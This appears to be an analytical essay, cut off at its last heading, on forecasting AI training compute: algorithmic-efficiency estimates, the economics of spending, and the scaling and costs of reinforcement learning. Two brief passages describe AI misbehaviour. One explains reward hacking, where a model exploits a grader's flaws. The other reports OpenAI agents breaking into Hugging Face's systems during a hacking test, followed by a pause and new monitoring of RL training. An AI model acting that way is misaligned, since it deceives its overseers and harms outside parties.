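Forecasters' most cited estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, A, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their version lets the "effective" number of parameters and tokens grow each year even if the actual numbers stay the same, and the fitted growth rate measures algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which most people round to 3x. The estimate covers only pre-training and is now historical, because the data end before reasoning models existed.

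Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and broader tests. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shares a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly reduction in compute needed is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. The individual families gave 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range with statistical error was 1x to 50x.

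Scher used a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a score fell at a median rate of 16x a year, and a weighted average gave about 60x. Neither figure is precise, because results for single scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

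| Estimate | Models | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training, distilled models excluded | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |

Other figures fall within this spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho, who led both Epoch AI studies in the table, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His guess was 10x including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he said it might change from day to day.

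### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reach an old capability falls for later developers. How much further better algorithms take a developer already at the frontier is a separate question. Followers have help that frontier developers lack, because they know the result is possible, may know how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. A commenter on the post objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so these two models don't account for the result. The objection does explain cases like Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp well enough, since nobody improved algorithms 130-fold in twelve weeks.

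Some of the apparent savings are compute that the estimates leave out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the performance of its "teacher", BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Once the teacher's training is counted, the first developer to reach that performance gets no such saving. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. Scher kept them in, arguing that future developers will have existing models to learn from anyway. That argument holds for developers who are catching up, but not for a forecast of C at the frontier, because the leading developer has to train the teacher.

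Reasoning models also shift compute by doing more work at inference. Scher compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40x a year. But it is more expensive to use because it produces many more tokens for each answer.

The lower estimates have statistical problems of their own. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to have the most compute, it is hard to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. The 2025 estimate depends heavily on k, whose value is based on twelve models. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of newer models that developers trained with those tests in mind.

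Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in open training data between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data explain most of the gain. Better data still save compute, so this doesn't change A as defined here, but it means future savings depend on whether developers can keep improving their data.

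### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates in the table assume that A grows with time, whatever the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the innovations together, including the change from LSTMs (the standard design for language models before 2017) to transformers (the standard since), saved 7.9x at the smallest scale. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x, so the innovations partly overlap.

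The exception was the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loose error threshold and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this trend to about 1.3e22 FLOP, the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a saving of 352x. Replacing an early rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with a better one, known as Chinchilla, saves a further 3.7x, which also depends on scale. All other changes contribute about 2.6x. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

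So a developer who never trained larger models would have gained much less from the same discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the 2.6x into a growth rate of 0.09 a year, or about 9%. If that rate also held in the future, a developer couldn't keep C constant and expect A to keep tripling. Most of the saving would appear only as C grew.

This is a large conclusion to draw from small experiments. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training and rely on other people's estimates for data. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. On the other hand, a University of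 Chicago team reviewed past innovations and found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate (Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*). Scale dependence is probably part of the explanation but not all of it.

### What efficiency growth implies for compute

Since E = A × C, the growth of C is the growth of effective compute divided by the growth of efficiency. Suppose developers want effective compute to grow 12x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar figure, multiplying 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x.

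| Growth in A per year | Growth in C if E grows 12x | Growth in E if C grows 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4x | 15x |
| 6x | 2x | 30x |
| 16x | 0.75x | 80x |

If efficiency grows 3x a year, training compute (C) still has to quadruple every year, but if efficiency grows 16x, C shrinks by a quarter every year. A forecaster could therefore project a steep rise or a decline in C, depending on which published estimate they choose.

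But the 12x in the middle column is a calculated figure, not an observation of what developers want. *From AGI to ASI* built its version from growth in compute and an assumed 3x for algorithms. If algorithms have really improved 6x a year while the largest runs grew 5x, effective compute has been growing 30x a year, as the last column shows. A forecaster who accepts the higher estimate of A but keeps the old target for E is implicitly assuming that developers will soon want slower growth in effective compute. The 16x row also misapplies a catch-up rate to a formula about the frontier. Better algorithms would lower C only if efficiency began to grow faster than developers wanted effective compute to grow, which depends on what they gain from more effective compute.

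### When developers spend the saving

A simplified model shows what decides the matter. A developer trains one model. Its value, V, depends on effective compute, and each FLOP costs p. The developer chooses C to maximise

V(A × C) − p × C

One more FLOP adds A units of effective compute, each worth V′(E), the slope of the value curve. It is worth buying as long as A × V′(E) is greater than p, so the developer stops where

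V′(E) = p / A

The right-hand side is the price of a unit of effective compute. When A triples, this price falls to a third. C then rises if the developer responds by buying more than three times as much effective compute, and falls if it buys less than that. In economic terms, C rises when the price elasticity of demand for effective compute is greater than one.

The shape of V determines the response. Let s be a constant that sets how valuable models are overall.

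If V = s × E^a, with a between 0 and 1, each extra unit of effective compute is worth less than the one before, but value keeps growing without limit. Solving for C gives

C = (a × s / p)^(1/(1−a)) × A^(a/(1−a))

The exponent on A is positive, so better algorithms always raise training compute, C. With a = 0.5, tripling A triples C, and effective compute grows ninefold.

If V = s × ln(E), then V′(E) = s / E, and the condition becomes E = s × A / p. Dividing by A gives C = s / p, which does not depend on A. The developer therefore spends p × C = s on training however good the algorithms are, and uses the whole saving from better algorithms to gain capability. This case best supports holding training spending constant. Training FLOP would still grow as chips got cheaper, by 49% a year if prices kept falling at the recent rate.

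If value approaches a ceiling, as in V = ceiling − s × E^(−b), the solution is

C = (b × s / p)^(1/(1+b)) × A^(−b/(1+b))

The exponent on algorithmic efficiency, A, is now negative. With b = 1, tripling A cuts training compute, C, to 0.58 times its old level. Effective compute still rises to 1.7 times its old level, so even this developer uses part of the efficiency gain to train a more capable model.

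These formulas are an illustration. They leave out competition, which can make a small lead over a rival worth paying for, and budget limits. A developer who wants to spend more than investors will provide spends the limit, and then A has no effect on C. The formulas also leave out limits on chip supply. If there are no more chips to buy, better algorithms raise p, not C. Finally, they leave out the cost of serving users, which developers can reduce by using extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute saves about one order of magnitude of inference compute.

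### Which case fits the evidence

We can't determine the shape of V from measured capability, because different measures of the same models give different shapes. A language model's prediction error falls towards a minimum, which matches the ceiling case. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of b = 0.093 for this decline, at which tripling A would lower C by only 9%. The capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises with the logarithm of compute, which matches the constant-spending case.

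The same paper relates its score to "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Horizon grows as e^(3.69 × score), so with k = 0.168 it grows as compute to the power 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. If a model's value were proportional to the length of the tasks it can do, this would be the first case with a = 0.62, and tripling A would raise C sixfold. With the values of k from the three LLaMA families, a is between 0.44 and 0.74, so C rises with A for all three on this measure. Benchmark data cannot settle the economic question of whether customers pay in proportion to prediction accuracy, benchmark scores or task length.

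Past spending points towards the first case. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. Developers did not use these efficiency gains to reduce training compute. In the model above, efficiency growth of 3x a year and cheaper chips would together produce the 3.5x annual growth in the cost of frontier runs if a were about 0.46.

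But this calculation assumes that s stayed constant, and it almost certainly didn't. As AI products gained customers and investors' expectations rose, a model of any given quality became more valuable. A developer with a logarithmic V would also increase spending 3.5x a year if s grew at that rate. So better algorithms may not have caused the rise in spending, which shows only that they didn't lower compute by more than other factors raised it.

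*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a fuller economic model of a developer that sells access to its LLMs, and assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and hardware improves 1.37x. In most versions of the model, the observed 5x annual growth in training compute is faster than the profit-maximizing rate. The two rates match only if customers' willingness to pay for further improvements diminishes very slightly as quality rises. Either demand for quality is unusually strong, or developers are spending for reasons outside the model, such as competition or revenue they hope for much later. Growth driven by those outside reasons could end even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

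Falling prices probably raised computing's share of the economy at first, but later stopped doing so. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, an essay from early 2025, describes how the price of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Until 2000, spending on computers grew from almost nothing to about 1% of the American economy. That share then declined, although computation kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that demand became saturated, because a second smartphone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time. Epoch AI expects demand for AI to take longer to saturate, because software that could do human jobs would have a far larger market than software that answers questions. The argument for rising C therefore depends on a forecast about AI capabilities.

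### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

The essay responded to a prediction that AI developers would need fewer chips. Many commentators had reached this conclusion after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, followed by R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was among those who responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI agreed with the conclusion but thought the analogy was weak. Most studies of energy markets find that greater efficiency lowers total consumption, even though people use up some of the saving, and AI could follow the same pattern. Epoch AI based its argument instead on the kind of improvement DeepSeek had made. Some methods, such as distillation,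 mainly give more developers access to existing capabilities, but DeepSeek's changes to the model's design should also work at the largest scales, which makes a frontier training run more worthwhile.

Epoch AI also described V3 as an ordinary example of algorithmic progress, which is harder to accept. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, five months before V3. Over five months, efficiency growth of 3x a year gives a saving of 1.6x, and even 60x a year gives only 5.5x. A tenfold saving was well ahead of these trends unless Llama was inefficient, as Scher's commenter believed. Probably V3 was ahead of trend and Llama was also inefficient. Either way, the tenfold figure measures the compute saved in matching an existing model, and it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast of frontier demand.

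Developers' next decisions went against the prediction. Grok 4 set a new record for training compute in July 2025, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute nearly doubled, and in 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run yet. The 2025 figures are weaker evidence, because developers had committed much of that money to data centres before V3 appeared. Astra is a better test because by then OpenAI had had well over a year to choose smaller runs.

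GPT-5 is the only major case that looks like what the commentators expected. Its pre-training run was smaller, but OpenAI's total spending on training and experiments still rose.

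## What reinforcement learning adds to training compute

OpenAI could make GPT-5's pre-training run smaller because it had shifted its effort to reinforcement learning (RL). RL started as such a small part of training that developers could increase it many times over with little effect on total training compute, C. Once RL takes about as much compute as pre-training, it can keep growing only if the budget for the whole run grows too.

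### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same step thousands of times. The model first generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. A checker then scores them. In mathematics the checker can be a program that compares final answers, and in coding it can be a set of tests. Where no program can judge the result, another model may grade it. Finally, an algorithm updates the model's weights.

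GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

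In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 48 problems per training step, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so one step could produce about 11 million tokens.

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, and training on it takes another 6N. RL therefore uses about 8N FLOP per token, a quarter of it for generation. If the developer discards half the attempts before the update, the total falls to 5N per generated token and generation's share rises to 40%. Checking the attempts with a program adds almost nothing, but a grading model of the same size that reads every attempt adds another 2N.

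### Why generation ties up chips

Generation takes a much larger share of chip-time than of FLOP. During an update, the chips can process all of the text's tokens in parallel because the text already exists, but during generation the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. For every new token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and they do little arithmetic with each weight, so they spend most of the time moving data.

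In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 50% of the time in an RL step for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 55% for one with 32 billion. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured 64% to 82%, and the share rose as the researchers allowed longer attempts.

Chips can generate many attempts at once, which makes better use of each read from memory. But some attempts are much longer than others, and the batch shrinks as the short ones finish. In an example from *EfficientRollout* (2026) with a 7-billion-parameter model, half of the attempts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took 88 seconds. For two thirds of the generation time, only the last 1% of attempts were still running. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one training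 run on a 32-billion-parameter model, GPUs spent about half of their time waiting for the slowest worker.

Developers can reduce the waiting by giving generation and updating separate chips. Khatri and colleagues let the generating chips work continuously and sent them new weights even mid-attempt, with the updates running at most eight steps ahead. The model reached about the same performance with less compute than under a more conventional arrangement. But *TAILROLL* finds that such methods don't remove the idle time, and attempts generated with outdated weights can make training less accurate. The same problems recur during training, so *NgramRL* (2026) instead uses earlier attempts to guess the next few tokens, which lets the model check several at once.

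These measurements allow a rough conversion between FLOP and chip-time. If generation takes 25% of the FLOP and 70% of the time, chips run about seven times slower during generation than during updates. If utilisation is 40% during updates, it averages 16% over the whole step. One FLOP of RL then takes 2.5 times as much chip-time as one FLOP of pre-training at 40% utilisation. The factor is 1.5 if generation takes half of the step's time and 3.75 if it takes four fifths.

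If RL accounts for 20% of a run's FLOP and pre-training for 80%, RL would take 38% of the chip-time at the middle factor of 2.5. Any figure for RL's share of training should therefore give the unit, FLOP or chip-time. The factor of 2.5 is only a guide, because the measurements come from research systems with models far below frontier size and the leading developers may have better software.

### Why rapid growth was invisible at first

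The tenfold growth in RL every four months that Epoch AI cited amounts to a thousandfold in a year. Take a model with 100 units of pre-training and 1 unit of RL, both in FLOP, and hold pre-training at a constant level:

| Month | RL | Total | Growth of total in four months | RL share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% | 50% |
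| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | 91% |

RL compute grows tenfold in every row. In the first four months, this raises the total by only 9%, which is far too small for outsiders to detect when their estimates of C can be wrong by a factor of two. In the last four months, the same tenfold growth multiplies the total by 5.5.

Few developers could supply the compute in the last row. If the compute budget for a training run grows fivefold a year, it rises from 101 units to 505 by month 12, when RL alone would require 1,000. RL and pre-training together exceed the budget during the tenth month. The developer can delay this by cutting pre-training, or by taking chips from experiments or users, but it can do each only once. RL's share of the budget can't exceed 100%, so in the long run RL can't grow faster than the whole budget.

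The timing of the slowdown depends mostly on where RL started. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it takes eight months to match pre-training when it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, and twelve months when it starts at 0.1%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, assumed tenfold growth every three to five months and projected that RL would catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026. RL would then grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which the essay put at about 4x a year.

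The evidence for the fast pace is slim because it comes from one jump between two models, which does not establish a trend. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in 2024. A chart in the launch video for its successor, o3, showed ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and Epoch AI puts the two releases four months apart. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis. Epoch AI reasonably inferred that it showed RL compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already solved about 25% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with that little total training compute could hardly have done so.

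### How much RL recent models used

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have said how much compute it used for RL. Khatri and colleagues cite its figure of 100,000 H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, a version of its R1 reasoning model that learned to reason through RL without first training on worked examples. They put this at 3.75% of pre-training compute. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for pre-training, so the percentage apparently compares chip-time rather than FLOP. If RL took 2.5 times as much chip-time per FLOP as pre-training, it would have used only 1.5% as many FLOP.

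Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much larger share for R1 itself. It assumed that RL generated 2 trillion tokens, which for a model with 37 billion active parameters gives about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pre-training. This looks too high, because 100,000 hours on H800s deliver only about 3.6e23 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed, and RL runs well below full speed. The estimate could still be right if R1 needed several times as much RL as R1-Zero.

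Two other developers published enough detail for Epoch AI to estimate their RL compute. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which is around 1e23 FLOP. The Llama model it started from had taken 4e25 FLOP to train. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for only 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 460 million tokens, or 4e19 FLOP.

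Neither case is strong evidence about the frontier, because both models first learned from reasoning examples generated by other companies' models, and copying a reasoning model takes less RL than creating one. Nvidia's model used examples from R1, and Microsoft's used examples from OpenAI's o3-mini.

xAI seems to have used the most RL relative to pre-training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint from November 2025, reproduces a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in which RL compute is about as large as pre-training compute. If so, half of the model's estimated 5e26 FLOP went to RL, well over a thousand times as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the chart measures chip-time, RL's share of the FLOP would be nearer 30%.

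| Model | RL compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | Microsoft's step count, converted by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | Nvidia's chip-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75%, apparently in chip-time | DeepSeek's figure, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | estimate by Epoch AI, probably too high |
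| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |

In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that every company's spending on RL was still small, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Late that year, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to equal amounts of RL and pre-training but not quite there. OpenAI did not give the split between RL and pre-training when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

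### Returns that level off

Whether developers keep increasing RL depends on what the extra compute buys. Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of this, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers set 1,000 problems aside, tested the model on them every 100 steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

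pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / x)^B)

Here x is the RL compute used so far, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the team's best method, a model gets 1% of the possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, and 99% at ten times M. Nearly all of the improvement therefore falls within a hundredfold range of compute, and further RL on the same model and problems adds almost nothing.

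The curves predicted longer runs well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours forecast the pass rate up to 45,000.

Some choices changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, while others raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts, of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who reaches the ceiling can therefore raise it, but mostly by methods that need more compute, such as longer attempts and larger models.

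The study covers a shorter range than forecasters need. It tested predictions two to three times beyond the data, while frontier RL compute was supposedly growing tenfold every few months. Its longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, perhaps 1e23 to 4e23 FLOP, or around a thousandth of what Grok 4 may have used. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same gain. Both fitted the data very well and gave reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the compute, but they did less well in coding and planning. So the available data don't show where a frontier model's ceiling lies, or whether the model is near it.

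### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that RL is a compute-intensive way to improve a model. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of AIME results, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the RL line is half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.

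Ord found the same pattern in o3's training curve, where 10,000 times as much RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%. Ord also found it when comparing models at different lengths of reasoning. o3, trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

Poor returns mattered little while RL used a small share of training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, as in the last row of the series above. Ord therefore expected another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which RL could no longer be scaled up without greatly increasing total training compute.

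Ord also estimated how much RL compute would have to grow to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take 100 times the pre-training compute. Earlier studies equate that increase with about 1,000 times the inference compute. By his rule, RL would need a million times the compute to achieve the same improvement.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that more inference often beats more RL on tasks a model can already solve, but doubted the 10,000x figure because the slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord also found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which weakens this objection. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is more doubtful. GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens, which would fit the rule if it had used ten times as much RL, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

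Epoch AI's better objection is that RL algorithms have improved. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope had doubled since o1, the 10,000x would shrink to 100x, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. RL cost so little at first that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. But nobody outside the company knows how far its slope has improved, and the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3.

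RL can also teach a model to do tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of inference. Ord accepts that RL makes much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times longer in one comparison of two Anthropic models. RL compute and inference compute are therefore partly complements, and an exchange rate between them understates RL's value to a developer who wants a model for long tasks.

### The best split between pre-training and RL

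Ord's argument seems to imply that RL will stop growing. But a developer compares RL with the alternative, which is more pre-training, and that has diminishing returns too. Let P be pre-training compute and R be RL compute, and suppose that a model's quality is

a × ln(P) + b × ln(R)

For a fixed total P + R, quality is highest when R / P = b / a. Ord's estimate that 100 times the pre-training is worth a million times the RL means a = 3b. The best ratio of RL to pre-training is then one to three, so RL should take 25% of the total at any budget. If Epoch AI is right and the slope has doubled, the share rises to 40%. Ord and Epoch AI disagree by a factor of 100 about how much RL replaces a given amount of inference, but their estimates give totals of 1.33 and 1.67 times the pre-training compute. In both cases, RL compute grows as fast as pre-training compute.

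These shares apply to whichever resource is scarce. A developer short of chip-time would give RL 25% to 40% of its chip-time, which is only about 12% to 21% of its FLOP if RL takes 2.5 times as much chip-time per FLOP. The calculation is rough because it treats the two stages as independent, which they are not, and ignores ceilings.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the trade-off between pre-training and RL in small models that play chess. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of FLOP in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A formula fitted to all the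 runs gave a best RL share of about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million.

More pre-training gave the model a better starting point for RL and increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so starting RL early on a weak model wasted compute. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics, though that test didn't measure the best share of compute to spend on RL. RL also helped less when the model had 16 chances to solve each puzzle. By that measure, extra pre-training was often the better use of compute for larger models.

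The chess results agree surprisingly well with the 25% to 40% from the formula, but neither is strong evidence about a frontier model. The formula was fitted only up to 1e21 FLOP, about a million times below Astra's likely compute. It also isn't safe to assume that the share keeps rising. In the mathematical model of the training stages in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), the best RL share can rise with the budget over some ranges and fall over others. RL is also worth more in that model when the fine-tuning examples contain more errors.

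A single ratio doesn't show how developers divide their RL compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that the same RL budget can go toward a larger model, more attempts, more updates or more careful feedback. A developer that divides this budget badly would measure poor returns to RL and conclude that it should do less RL.

### Tasks and checkers

RL needs problems of the right difficulty. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at it, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail, in which case the model learns nothing from them. The same is true of a problem it solves 99% of the time, except that the attempts all succeed. As training goes on, problems move from too hard to useful to too easy, so the developer needs a continuing supply of harder ones. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped problems that the model already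 solved at least 90% of the time.

By a rough calculation, a frontier RL run might need about 80 million problems. If a developer uses 1e27 FLOP on RL for a model with 100 billion active parameters, at 8N FLOP per token, the run will process 1.25e15 tokens. The estimate of 80 million assumes that each attempt has 100,000 tokens and that the model makes 16 attempts at each problem on each of ten passes through the set. Khatri and colleagues had 53,000 problems. These inputs are illustrative, but existing sets of mathematics problems look too small under any plausible choice.

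According to Epoch AI, the time it takes to build tasks may already have kept RL from growing faster than tenfold every four months. Developers can pay people to write tasks or use models to generate them. They can also build environments that each support many tasks, such as a simulated office computer or a large body of software. Making and testing tasks and environments takes compute outside the final run, as producing synthetic data does.

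A task is useful for reinforcement learning only if something can check the result. It is uncertain how well skills from mathematics and programming carry over to work such as writing a legal strategy, where no program can decide whether the answer is good. A model can grade such work, but this takes more compute, and the grader's mistakes become part of the training signal. The model being trained may learn to exploit those mistakes and earn high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the checker is bad, more compute makes this worse because the model has more chances to find the flaw.

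### Longer attempts

Making attempts longer is the easiest way to use more compute without adding tasks. In the example above, attempts of 1 million tokens would cut the number of problems needed from 80 million to 8 million. Customers also want agents that can work for hours, and those agents need practice at long tasks.

But longer tasks give rewards less often. Patel and colleagues model an attempt as a series of T decisions that earns a reward only if every decision is right. If each is right with probability p, the chance of a reward is p^T. With 50 decisions and p = 0.9, that chance is 0.5%, and RL makes hardly any progress. With p = 0.99, it is 61%. A better starting model therefore makes longer tasks learnable, which is a reason for the two stages to grow together. Fine-tuning on examples before RL also shortens the slow early phase, as Patel and colleagues observed in a real language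 model with 1 billion parameters.

Even a successful attempt gives the model little information for the compute it takes, because one score covers a very long text. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training, where every token has a correct answer. Checkers that score individual steps would help, but they are harder to build.

Long attempts also take time that extra chips can't easily reduce. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 1 million tokens takes 2.8 hours. If every step waits for such an attempt, a 90-day run fits fewer than 800 steps, compared with 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Letting the updates run eight steps ahead would allow several times as many steps. Developers can also make each step larger, though larger batches eventually bring less benefit.

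None of these limits is as firm as the budget. Better algorithms have already made RL more efficient, new domains supply new tasks, and larger models have higher performance ceilings. RL will most likely become a lasting part of C, accounting for between a tenth and a half of the FLOP and a larger share of the chip-time, and then grow roughly in step with pre-training. In a forecast, this would raise C once, to 1.1 to 2 times the compute of pre-training alone, without permanently raising its growth rate.

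### OpenAI's largest planned run

Safety concerns also led OpenAI to delay a large RL run in 2026. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it did smaller training runs and tested its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

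OpenAI did not give the size of the run or its share of the model's training compute. The company was still planning larger RL runs almost two years after o1, which suggests it had not found the returns to be exhausted. The announcement doesn't show whether RL compute was growing faster than pre-training compute.

The new safeguards also take compute. OpenAI now monitors all RL training in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If generation takes a quarter of the FLOP in RL, monitoring adds about 5% to the total. If the 20% applies to chip-time instead, and generation takes 70% of chip-time, monitoring adds 14%. Both increases are small compared with a tenfold increase in RL, but a pause of several weeks matters more to a company that releases a new model every few months.

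## How developers divide compute between experiments, training and serving users

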